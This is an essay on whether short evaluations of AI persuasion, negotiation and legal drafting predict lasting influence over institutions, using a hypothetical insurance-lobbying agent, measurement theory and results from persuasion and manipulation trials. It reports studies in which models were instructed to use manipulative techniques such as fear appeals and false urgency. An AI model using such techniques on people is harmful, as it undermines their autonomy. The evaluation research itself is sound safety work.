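# Do short tests of persuasion, negotiation and legal drafting predict long-run influence over institutions?

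## What the tests measure and what they are meant to predict

An influence evaluation tests how far an AI system can change what people believe or do. Developers and government institutes run these tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often before release. The tests matter more as models become agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using email, documents and other software. Besides persuading one person in a chat, a capable agent might make lasting changes to what a legislature, agency, court or company decides.

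Evaluators rarely test that larger ability as a whole. They split it into skills such as persuading, bargaining and drafting legal text, and score each skill separately with a short component test. These tests normally run in episodes. An episode lasts from the first message to the score, and the model keeps no memory from one episode to the next. The scores help people worried about institutions only if they predict the right criterion, the real outcome the tester wants to forecast. Here the criterion is institutional influence, meaning a lasting change in an institution's decisions, rules or appointments that would not have happened without the agent.

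Suppose a trade association of home insurers in one US state hands its lobbying to an AI agent. The state's insurance rule lets insurers limit cover on a "vacant" home, defined as one that has stood empty for sixty days. The association wants that reduced to thirty days and gives the agent two years to get the rule changed. Landlords and consumer groups will object.

### Why evaluators split influence into parts

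Testing the agent on that campaign itself would take two years, and by then its developer would probably have replaced the model. *Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes staff adapting their methods to each new model during "time-bound pre-deployment testing".

Much of the rest would be unethical to test. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) consider it indefensible to cause real harm in human experiments, so they use small stakes and debrief participants afterwards. Researchers could not debrief a whole state. The homeowners who lost cover under the new definition would not have agreed to take part, and neither would the officials who thought they were dealing with an ordinary lobbyist.

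Even a tester willing to wait indefinitely and cause real harm would get only one data point. The department changes the rule or it doesn't, and either result could be luck. Simulation avoids the harm, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, calls exhaustive long-horizon evaluation intractable because the number of possible action sequences grows combinatorially. An agent with ten options at each of twenty decisions has 10^20 possible campaigns.

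Splitting a capability into parts also lets testers see which parts are improving from model to model, possibly well before any model has the full capability. For the risk of losing control over AI systems, the AI Security Institute breaks a top-level capability into sub-capabilities, arranges them in a directed acyclic graph (boxes joined by one-way arrows, with no loops) and builds tests for all of them. Its benchmark for self-replication, a system's ability to copy itself across the internet, has 50 tasks.

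### The split in practice

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and other laboratories and universities, gave an early and influential list of nine dangerous capabilities. The list has separate entries for deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, and long-horizon planning. Political strategy comes closest to institutional influence, since it covers the planning needed to gain political influence among many other actors. The paper suggests high scores in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations as a sign of this capability, but forecasting is a separate skill. Shevlane and colleagues also thought that the riskiest scenarios would combine several capabilities, but left the question of which ones to further research.

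More recently, the UK institute's Human Influence team has split influence into three capabilities, described in Gausen's (2025) talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is producing output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. The team has tested all three, on nearly 100,000 people in total, and its relationship study ran for a month.

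Gausen acknowledges that the division is artificial, since a system may lie to win someone over or use the rapport it has built to persuade them. She adds that influence depends on the user and the context and can accumulate with repeated exposure. Cost, however, pushes evaluators towards simpler tests. Of the five kinds she describes, the two most common are also the cheapest: checks on whether a model refuses to manipulate, and automated conversations with a simulated user. Evaluators can run both regularly, but neither involves a person who might change their mind. Red teaming by experts, monitoring of real usage and randomised trials with human participants all take more work, and the team regards the trials as the gold standard.

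Other evaluators use different categories. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides persuasion risk into environment, threat and capability, and one of its test environments pairs a model playing an influencer with a model playing a voter. These schemes tend to leave out negotiation and legal drafting. A 2026 job advertisement for the AI Security Institute's influence team lists eight research topics, including sycophancy and advice-giving, but neither of these skills. Anyone who wants scores for all three skills will probably have to combine them from separate lines of research.

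In the DeepMind manipulation study, for example, a participant rates a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, exchanges at least five rounds of messages with the model (or, in the control group, turns over information cards) and rates the belief again. The participant then completes two small tests of behaviour, one a commitment in principle and the other involving money. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model was highly effective in finance, less so in public policy and least of all in health, and results in one domain did not strongly predict results in the others. Part of the gap between domains may come from the design, because the health cards were unusually convincing by themselves. Still, if a finance score is a poor guide to a health score half an hour later, it is unlikely to be a good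 guide to a two-year campaign in an insurance department.

### What influence is, and why it is hard to measure

Predicting institutional influence requires some way of recognising it, and political scientists have struggled with this for a long time. A standard starting point is the definition given by Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p1 be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

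M = p1 − p2.

In his illustration, the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for it on television and 0.1 if he stays silent, so M is 0.3. The definition of institutional influence used above also compares the outcome with what would happen if the agent did nothing, but it further requires that the change last.

M contains two probabilities, and neither can be determined from a single campaign, because a campaign produces only one outcome under one of the two conditions. Suppose Dahl's figures held for the vacancy rule, with a 40% chance of success with the agent and 10% without. An experimenter would need about 32 campaigns with an agent and 32 without, all on comparable rules in comparable states, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

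Dahl saw no valid way to compare actors' influence on a single scale that combines the range of things they can bring about, the number of people affected and the change in probability. He pointed out that inducing 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is hardly equivalent to inducing 49 senators to do so. Persuasion studies that recruit through crowd-working platforms, as the DeepMind study did, are closer to the undergraduate case. Dahl also set two simple but important conditions. The action must come before the response, and the two parties must have some connection, or at least an opportunity for one.

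Researchers who study interest groups have had to work without experiments. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives three reasons why influence is hard to measure. Groups work through several channels, including direct lobbying, public campaigns and the selection of officials. They also lobby against each other, so a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. And they can act at any stage, from setting the agenda to implementation. If the association did all its work before the insurance department proposed thirty days, and nobody lobbied afterwards, an observer might wrongly conclude that the association had done nothing.

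Dür then reviews three methods. One is process tracing, which uses documents and interviews to follow the causal chain from what a group wanted, through its contacts with officials, to the decision. It tends to underestimate influence because researchers can miss conversations that left no record. An AI agent might reduce this problem a little, since its logs could preserve every message it sent, but they would not show why an official changed her mind.

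An easier method is to ask insiders who has influence. Their answers can reflect every channel of influence at once, but they measure reputation rather than influence itself. Dür reports that in European trade policy, campaigning organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of the campaigning organisations. Respondents may also have reasons to exaggerate or to be modest.

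The remaining method, preference attainment, compares the final decision with what the group wanted. According to *Studying preference attainment using spatial models*, the field has largely converged on this method despite having tens of competing definitions of influence. It can detect influence that nobody saw being exercised, and it works across many cases. But it tends to overestimate influence, because it credits a group with outcomes that would have happened anyway. Dahl had met an extreme version of this when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their votes. A senator who always guessed the majority's view and voted with it would rank at the top while influencing no one, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. An agent that worked only on issues where its client was about to win would be overrated in the same way. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) takes up a related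 difficulty by surveying interest group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of groups that hardly lobby, to see how far such groups get what they want anyway.

The result also depends on the baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of success differ according to whether researchers consider the reversion point, the policy that would apply if no new decision were made. If the department settles on 45 days, the association has gained 15 days compared with the existing rule. But if the old rule had been about to expire, leaving insurers free to write their own definition, the same 45 days would be a defeat.

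Dür advises combining methods so that one method's underestimate offsets another's overestimate, though he acknowledges that their results may conflict. This uncertainty makes the component tests hard to validate. If scores correlate weakly with influence, the tests might be poor, or the record of who influenced what might be too noisy to reveal a real relationship. Even a strong correlation might only show that capable agents choose causes they can win.

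### What the component tests touch

The insurers' campaign breaks down into roughly seven steps. A real one would loop back and repeat some of them.

| Step | What the agent has to do | Component test that touches it |
|---|---|---|
| Find who decides | Discover that a deputy commissioner controls the wording | None |
| Get a meeting | Obtain time from an official who owes the association nothing | None |
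| Draft text | Write a thirty-day definition that fits the rest of the rule | Legal drafting |
| Bargain with opponents | Offer landlords a notice period if they drop their objection | Negotiation |
| Wait for an opening | Hold the proposal until the department reopens the rule | None |
| Win adoption | Convince officials and answer public comments | Persuasion |
| Prevent repeal | Keep the definition in place under a new commissioner | None |

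Even the three matches are partial, because each test provides something the agent would have to secure for itself in the campaign. A persuasion test provides a listener who has agreed to take part, a negotiation test provides a counterpart who has come to make a deal, and a drafting test provides an assignment.

Defenders of component tests can answer that the gaps are less serious than they look. Institutions consist of people who read, talk and make deals, and a two-year campaign is a long series of such encounters, so an agent that does better in each should do better overall. Evaluators can also add tests for the untested steps, because these are skills too: finding the decision-maker is research, getting a meeting is persuasion by email, and waiting for an opening is forecasting. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, as long as higher-scoring agents achieve more on average over many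 campaigns. On this view, influence is roughly the sum of testable skills. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar claim about self-replication, that the combined success rates on sub-tasks give an effective estimate of the whole capability. However, self-replication is a series of technical steps that a program can check, while few steps in a lobbying campaign can be checked that way.

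The opposing view is that influence depends on sequence, timing and relationships, which no component test captures because they determine how useful the skills are rather than being additional skills. A perfect definition sent a year before the department reopens the rule is filed away and not used. A concession offered to landlords before they have organised achieves nothing, and they may learn from it what to ask for next. An official takes the agent's call in month twenty because of how the agent behaved in month three. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by a Washington think tank, describes an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate. AI supplies some of the rungs, but the actor also needs the others, which for political influence include an audience and a platform. A developer's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier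 Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise acknowledges that the path to a catastrophic outcome often involves many elements outside the model.

Short tests may also understate the influence of actors who already have what the tests leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that single-session, single-actor evaluations may underrepresent what an organised adversary can do. An association that has dealt with the insurance department for twenty years can lend its agent contacts and a reputation that no test provides, while a newly formed one has neither. Suppose both replace their agent with a model that scores ten points higher on persuasion. If influence is close to a sum of skills, the upgrade should be worth about the same to each. If persuasion works mainly in combination with contacts and reputation, the upgrade could be worth a great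 deal to the old association and almost nothing to the new one.

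## When skill scores can be added together

How much the ten-point upgrade is worth to each association depends on the combination rule, the formula that turns component scores into a composite score. Evaluators rarely write this rule down, but anyone who looks at three scores and decides that a model is "fairly capable overall" has used one, probably something close to an average.

Let p, b and d be an agent's scores for persuasion, bargaining and legal drafting, each between 0 and 1. Suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so it is good with people but poor at legal drafting. Agent B scores 0.7 on all three.

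| Rule | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | p + b + d | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Product | p × b × d | 0.243 | 0.343 |
| Weakest link | min(p, b, d) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sum with an interaction | p + b + d + 0.5pb | 2.505 | 2.345 |
| Order-dependent | Varies with the sequence of actions | Unknown from scores | Unknown from scores |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, since each rule has its own scale.

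An outcome is additive when it equals a weighted sum of the component scores, w₁p + w₂b + w₃d. The table sets every weight to 1, which produces a tie. If drafting counted double, B would lead by 2.8 to 2.4. Whatever the weights, an extra tenth of a point in persuasion raises every agent's outcome by the same amount, and a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The weakest-link rule, which doesn't allow this, would suit a campaign in which a badly drafted definition causes the proposal to fail however well the agent argues for it.

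Adding the term 0.5pb puts A ahead. This term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one skill depends on the level of another skill or on the situation. For instance, an agent that has already convinced officials may get better terms from landlords who expect to lose.

Order dependence means that the same actions give different results in a different order. For example, the agent gets one result if it sends its definition before the department reopens the rule and another if it sends it after. The agent's scores are the same in both cases, so no formula containing only p, b and d can produce both results.

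### Skills that multiply

The product rule has a well-known model in economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the part that malfunctioned on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind destroyed it. In his model a firm makes something by completing n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after that worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 might describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Expected output is

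E(y) = K^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B,

where K is capital, α governs how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when every task goes perfectly. If two agents run the same campaign with the same resources, they differ only in the bracket.

Small differences in skill compound quickly under this rule. Over the seven steps of the insurers' campaign, an agent with a q of 0.9 at every step keeps 48% of the maximum value, while an agent with 0.8 keeps 21%. Even with a q of 0.9 on the three steps that component tests cover, the result would depend on the other four. A test score is also not automatically a q, since a persuasion test might report how many percentage points people moved rather than the share of a campaign's value that survives the agent's attempts to persuade.

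In Kremer's model, improving one task adds more to the result when the other tasks go well. Raising persuasion by 0.1 adds 0.027 to Agent A's product and 0.049 to Agent B's, but it adds 0.1 to either agent's sum. Suppose the product is also multiplied by a score for contacts, 0.8 for the long-established association and 0.1 for the new one. If both use Agent B, the same improvement adds 0.039 to the old association's result and an eighth as much, 0.005, to the new one's.

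Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks are no substitute for one good one. This seems right for some parts of lobbying and wrong for others. An agent gets only one first meeting with a deputy commissioner, but it can write two hundred versions of a definition and submit the best. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job to the theory, in which two mediocre workers provide as much effective labour as one excellent worker. Drafting with plenty of review is probably closer to this second kind.

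Backups have a similar effect. Kremer gives the example of a second pilot who can take over if the first one fails, so each pilot's skill matters less when the other is good. Suppose the association's own lawyer catches nine in ten of the agent's bad drafts. If d is the chance of a good draft, A's effective drafting score rises from 0.3 to 0.93 and B's from 0.7 to 0.97. The products become 0.75 for A and 0.48 for B, so A now scores higher. An evaluator who tested the agents alone would have picked B, the wrong agent for any client with a competent lawyer.

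Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where a late mistake destroys more valuable work than an early one. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. By the same logic, the association should worry most about errors in month twenty-two. This differs from order dependence, because rearranging the tasks changes only how much work a failure wastes. The chance of final success is still the product of the same factors.

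### When separate scores still make sense

It would be tempting to conclude that separate scoring is pointless if skills multiply. But a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

log(p × b × d) = log p + log b + log d.

In natural logarithms, A's total is −1.41 and B's is −1.07, so B stays ahead, and each skill's contribution no longer depends on the others. An outcome is separable if its components contribute independently in this way, either on the original scale or after rescaling. A product of positive scores is therefore separable even though it isn't a sum of the original scores, so evidence that skills multiply doesn't by itself count against testing them one at a time.

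Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey gave an algebraic basis in 1964, is the general theory of when such a rescaling exists. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer describe its central question as whether a monotonic rescaling of the outcome can remove the interaction. A monotonic rescaling can change the distances between outcomes but not their order. The theory needs only a ranking of outcomes, which suits institutional influence because an observer may be confident that one campaign achieved more than another without being able to say how much more.

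Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, set out conditions that together guarantee an additive representation of two components. Apart from a consistent ranking, the most basic is independence. If one agent ranks above another when both have the same drafting score, it must also rank above the other at any other drafting score they share. Solvability requires that a change in one component can offset a change in the other, at least within limits. The Archimedean condition rules out any difference that is infinitely larger than another.

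The remaining condition is cancellation, and it is the least obvious. Take three levels of persuasion and three of bargaining, and suppose that an omniscient observer knew the chance of success for each combination:

| | Weak bargaining | Medium bargaining | Strong bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak persuasion** | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| **Medium persuasion** | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| **Strong persuasion** | 25% | 50% | 60% |

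More skill always helps in these invented figures, so independence holds. Moving from weak to medium persuasion gives a higher success rate than moving from weak to medium bargaining (20% against 15%). Moving from medium to strong persuasion also gives a higher rate than the equivalent move in bargaining (50% against 40%). If each skill made its own separate contribution, these two advantages would add up, and strong persuasion with weak bargaining would succeed more often than weak persuasion with strong bargaining. But it succeeds less often (25% against 35%), and no logarithm or other monotonic rescaling of the success rates can change that order. The condition that fails here is called double cancellation. Narens and Luce state the version for exact ties, called the Thomsen condition.

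To run this test on real campaigns, an evaluator would have to estimate nine success rates. At 32 campaigns per condition, the number Dahl's example required, that would take 288 campaigns, and even then the test would reliably detect only large differences. Passing it would not prove additivity, because independence and double cancellation are necessary but not sufficient, as Perline and colleagues point out.

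A further difficulty is that the original theory is deterministic, so it doesn't allow for noise. Perline and colleagues recommend the Rasch model, which is probabilistic. If P is the chance that a person passes a test item, the model sets ln(P/(1 − P)) equal to the person's ability plus the item's easiness. They applied it to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as employment history, treating the ability to complete parole as the underlying trait. The overall fit was, if anything, too good, and the ability estimates correlated 0.997 with those from a method that searched for the best rescaling without assuming its form. Yet six of the nine items failed a check on whether their easiness stayed the same across groups with different scores. If checks on additivity can produce such different results with 490 cases, data from a few dozen lobbying campaigns are unlikely to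 show clearly whether additivity holds.

An interaction that reverses a ranking defeats separability, however large the sample. Suppose Agent A drafts a vacancy definition that contradicts another part of the insurance code, and argues for it so well that the department adopts it within weeks. A court strikes it down, and embarrassed officials refuse to reopen the question. A less persuasive agent with the same draft would have failed early and could have tried again. Persuasion then helps when the drafting is good but hurts when it is bad. A monotonic rescaling preserves order, so it cannot turn that harm into a benefit.

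The weakest-link rule also violates independence, though less severely. Raising persuasion from 0.7 to 0.9 changes nothing if drafting is at 0.3, but helps if drafting is at 0.8. A product has the same problem when a factor is zero, where the logarithm is undefined. For example, an agent's skill at persuading officials makes no difference if none of them will ever open its messages.

Influence isn't separable into the three skill scores if it depends on the order of actions, because the scores don't record that order. In a legislature, for example, the order in which members vote on the same options can change which one wins. If influence also depends on something the scores leave out, such as a client's contacts, it can't be a function of the three scores alone. It might still be separable into a longer list of scores that included contacts, but evaluators would need a way to measure them.

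### Why a crude sum may predict well anyway

Evaluators who add scores have a good defence that doesn't depend on separability. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that sums with crude weights predict surprisingly well. A linear model is improper if its weights are set by some method other than fitting past data as closely as possible, such as making them all equal.

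In one case, Dawes tried to predict faculty ratings of 111 psychology graduate students who had spent some years in the department at the University of Oregon. He used three facts known at admission: an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's own judgements correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, though this comparison covered only 23 students. Weights fitted to one half of the sample and tested on the other half gave a correlation of 0.38, while equal weights gave 0.48.

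Fitted weights did worse because small samples make them unstable. Dawes suggests having 15 or 20 observations per predictor before expecting them to beat equal weights. In the one comparison he reports where fitted weights won, researchers had 861 psychiatric patients for 11 predictors. An evaluator with three component scores would therefore want 45 to 60 agents whose long-run influence was already known, and that many agents that had each finished a two-year campaign would be hard to find. Dawes also recommends equal weights when outcome data are unavailable. His example is a university selecting students for lifelong professional fulfilment, which it could not assess until at least twenty years after they had finished their doctorates. He proposes adding up the measures that probably predict it.

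The exact weights usually matter little. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80 with each other. A sum can also predict well when the true process is not a sum. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson that Dawes reanalysed, people estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters had set the value by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products (ij + jk + ik), so every property interacted with the others. People's estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values on average, while an equal-weight sum of i, j and k correlated 0.97.

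This should make critics of component testing cautious. Even if they are right that skills interact, a simple total could still rank most agents in roughly the right order. The realistic alternative is usually an expert who reads the scores and forms an overall impression, but Dawes's evidence suggests that experts are better at choosing what to look at than at combining it. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had no relation to how long the patients survived, but a regression that combined the individual features they had recorded did predict survival.

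The defence requires each predictor to be what Dawes calls conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher score goes with a better outcome whatever the other scores are. This combines monotonicity with the independence condition used in conjoint measurement, so the persuasive agent with the defective definition violates it. The evaluator must also standardise the scores before adding them, usually by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from the average. Otherwise a negotiation score in thousands of dollars would outweigh a persuasion score in percentage points.

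The candidates should also fall within the range that researchers have already studied. Over a narrow range, most smooth rules for combining scores are roughly like sums. If three skills vary independently and evenly between 0.5 and 1, their sum correlates 0.98 with their product, but if they vary between 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.85. Evaluators are most interested in new models that are far better than their predecessors at persuasion but no better at drafting. Such models lie outside the old range, in the region where a sum and a product differ most.

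Selection makes the full range of scores harder to study. Dawes notes that a university can follow only the students it admits, which narrows the range and makes the predictors look negatively related, since a student with a poor exam score usually got in because of good grades. Something similar could happen with agents if clients keep only those that are impressive in at least one skill. A weak persuader still at work after two years would then tend to be a good drafter.

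Dawes anticipated the objection that his criteria were short-term and that distant outcomes might behave differently. He agreed that they might, but replied that nobody had given a reason why sums of scores should lose accuracy faster over time than expert judgement. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers experts, but both methods could become nearly useless over long periods. Dawes also accepted that the distant future is harder to predict, partly because early success leads to more success. People considered outstanding get invited to outstanding institutions, where they meet outstanding colleagues. An agent that wins one rule change may likewise get a hearing on the next.

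### How high the correlation can go

Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and a criterion measured later. For an equal-weight sum, it follows from a formula that Dawes derives in a footnote. Suppose an evaluator adds k standardised tests, with a mean validity of r and a mean correlation of c between one test and another. The validity of the sum is

k·r / √(k + k(k − 1)·c).

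The numerator is the sum of each test's correlation with the criterion. The denominator is the standard deviation of the total score, which is larger when the tests are more strongly correlated with each other.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that persuasion, negotiation and drafting tests each have a validity of 0.3. If the tests are uncorrelated, their sum has a validity of 0.52. If they correlate 0.5 with one another, perhaps because the same general ability with language helps on all of them, the sum has a validity of 0.37. Squaring these validities gives the share of the variation in influence associated with the summed scores, which is about 27% if the tests are uncorrelated and 13% if they correlate 0.5.

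Adding more tests of the same kind would help little. With c at 0.5, a fourth test raises the validity from 0.37 to 0.38, and even an unlimited number would not raise it above 0.42. A fourth test that also had a validity of 0.3 but was uncorrelated with the others, perhaps one that measured an agent's ability to get meetings, would raise it from 0.37 to 0.45. An evaluator with money for one more test should therefore probably spend it on a step that nobody tests yet, even if the new test is no more valid than the existing ones.

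Measurement error lowers these figures further. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences, and one can estimate it by measuring the same things twice and correlating the results. Random error in either the test or the criterion weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × criterion reliability).

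If the composite score has a reliability of 0.8 and the influence measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation cannot exceed √0.4, or about 0.63, even if the underlying skill completely determines influence. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38. The 0.5 is a guess, but not a pessimistic one, since Dür warns that the main methods for measuring influence can contradict each other.

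The two kinds of error have different consequences. Noise in the record of who influenced what makes a test look worse than it is. Noise in the test itself makes the test worse, because an evaluator has to act on the noisy score. Kremer shows what an employer should do about noisy scores in a version of his model where firms see only a worker's test result. The best estimate of a worker's skill, on a logarithmic scale, is

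θ × log(test score) + (1 − θ) × log(typical skill),

where θ is the share of the variation in log scores that comes from true ability, in other words the reliability. When θ is 0.5 and a worker scores twice the typical level, the estimate is only about 1.4 times the typical level. An evaluator who picks the highest-scoring of twenty models should likewise expect it to be less exceptional than its score.

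### Predicting influence and explaining it

Even if the sum of the test scores predicts influence, that is very weak evidence that influence is a sum of the skills tested. People who argue about component tests often confuse these two claims.

Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, showed that an additive model can correlate highly with data that are not additive, using five sets of experimental data. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips. If their judgements had been additive, changing the right-hand chip would have had the same effect whatever the left-hand chip, and a graph with one line for each left-hand chip would have shown parallel lines. Instead, the gap between the highest and lowest lines more than doubled from one side of the graph to the other. The predictions of an additive model still correlated 0.983 with the judgements.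 Across the five data sets, the correlations ranged from 0.964 to 0.9997. The highest came from a task in which people chose a rod halfway in length between two others, even though no monotonic rescaling could make those data additive. Anderson explained that any plausible model predicts low responses to low inputs and high responses to high ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

For some purposes the correlation is all an evaluator needs. A government institute deciding which of thirty models to examine more closely can rank them by a sum, and it doesn't matter much if influence doesn't actually work that way. The choice of formula matters more when someone wants to forecast the effect of changing one component. Suppose a developer trains Agent A to refuse most attempts at persuasion, and its persuasion score falls from 0.9 to 0.3. If influence is a sum, it drops by 29%, from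 2.1 to 1.5. If it is a product, it drops by two thirds, from 0.243 to 0.081. Under the weakest-link rule it doesn't change, because A's poor drafting was already the limit. The results of these rules might correlate closely across the models an evaluator has tested and still lead to different conclusions about whether the safeguard is worth having.

Settling that disagreement requires an experiment that varies the skills separately, as Anderson's examples varied the two chips. This is easier with AI agents than with human lobbyists, since an evaluator can replace the model that drafts without changing the model that argues. If better drafting improves the result by the same amount for weak and strong persuaders, the plotted lines are parallel and it is reasonable to add the scores. If the lines are not parallel, the evaluator can look for a rescaling that makes them so, but Anderson warns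 that this freedom makes it easy to get a good fit even with a wrong model. Choosing which outcome to plot is harder. In a simulated insurance department, the lines would show how skills combine under the simulation's own rules, and whoever wrote those rules may have unintentionally determined the result.

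## Persuasion tests and lasting changes of mind

Of the three component tests, persuasion probably has the most evidence behind it, and researchers have begun to follow its effects over months and into real campaigns. The usual test is a randomised trial with volunteers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran theirs as follows:

1. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at about £12 an hour.
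2. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers took the average.
3. Software assigned the participant at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat, in which an AI discussed something neutral and non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.
4. The two exchanged text messages for up to ten turns, though the participant could leave after the second. The median persuasive conversation lasted about 14 minutes.
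5. The participant rated the proposal again.

The score is the attitude shift, which is the change in people's stated agreement, in percentage points, minus the change in the control group. Suppose average agreement rises from 45 to 60 among people who talk to the AI and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The control group heard no arguments, so its 2-point rise comes from something else, such as answering the same question twice. Subtracting it from the 15-point rise in the first group gives an AI effect of 13 points.

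### AI against skilled persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

| Human persuaders | Their attitude shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
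| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These humans were experienced, and the debaters had financial incentives to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a score for each individual in the first two experiments, and no individual's score exceeded the AI's average.

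Forty-three debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching meant to close the gap, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points afterwards, but their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Holding the AI to roughly human message length and speed worked better, reducing its lead over the coached debaters to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without these limits, the AI produced 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number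 of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

A persuasion score therefore depends partly on how much text the format lets the persuader deliver. The insurers' agent could write as much as it can produce in comments on the vacancy rule. On a twenty-minute call with the deputy commissioner, it would have to talk at human speed, and its advantage over a good human lobbyist might disappear. Speech also differs from text in other ways, so the restricted condition is only a rough guide to such a call. But an evaluator who reports one persuasion score for both situations probably overstates what the agent can do in one of them.

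The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children over seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with the control chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7p. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that fractions of a pound may tell us little about real donations. This seems right, because people may give away 21p simply because it's easier than thinking about it, and the AI's threefold lead might shrink or grow if £500 were at stake.

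### From belief to behaviour

The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues shows more about how beliefs relate to actions because it followed the belief ratings with two small tests of behaviour. The table compares people who talked to the model with people who read information cards. A view counts as reversed if it crossed the midpoint of the scale. The money came out of a small bonus.

| Domain | Belief | Commitment in principle | Money |
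|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view | More signed a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their view | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | More invested the bonus |
| Health | More people reversed their view, but only when the model had instructions to manipulate | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | No clear difference in supplement purchases |

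In public policy, the model changed what people thought and what they would sign, but not what they would pay for. In finance, the pattern was reversed. An evaluator with only the belief ratings could not have predicted either result. In public policy, the domain closest to lobbying, the extra effect did not extend to choices that required participants to give something up.

Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to make both kinds of commitment in health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons, while the other two countries often had similar results. These comparisons pool all conditions within each country, so some of the gap may come from national differences in how readily people sign petitions or give money. Even so,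 a score from British volunteers would be an unreliable basis for predicting what happens in an Indian ministry.

The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Some versions were told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, while others were given only a goal. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of messages from the versions told to manipulate contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% from the others. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change and disparaging other groups with more, but no technique was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations within conversations, so the model may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. An automated count of manipulative phrases costs far less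 than a trial, but here it would have rated one version as over three times as manipulative without showing that it was not significantly more effective.

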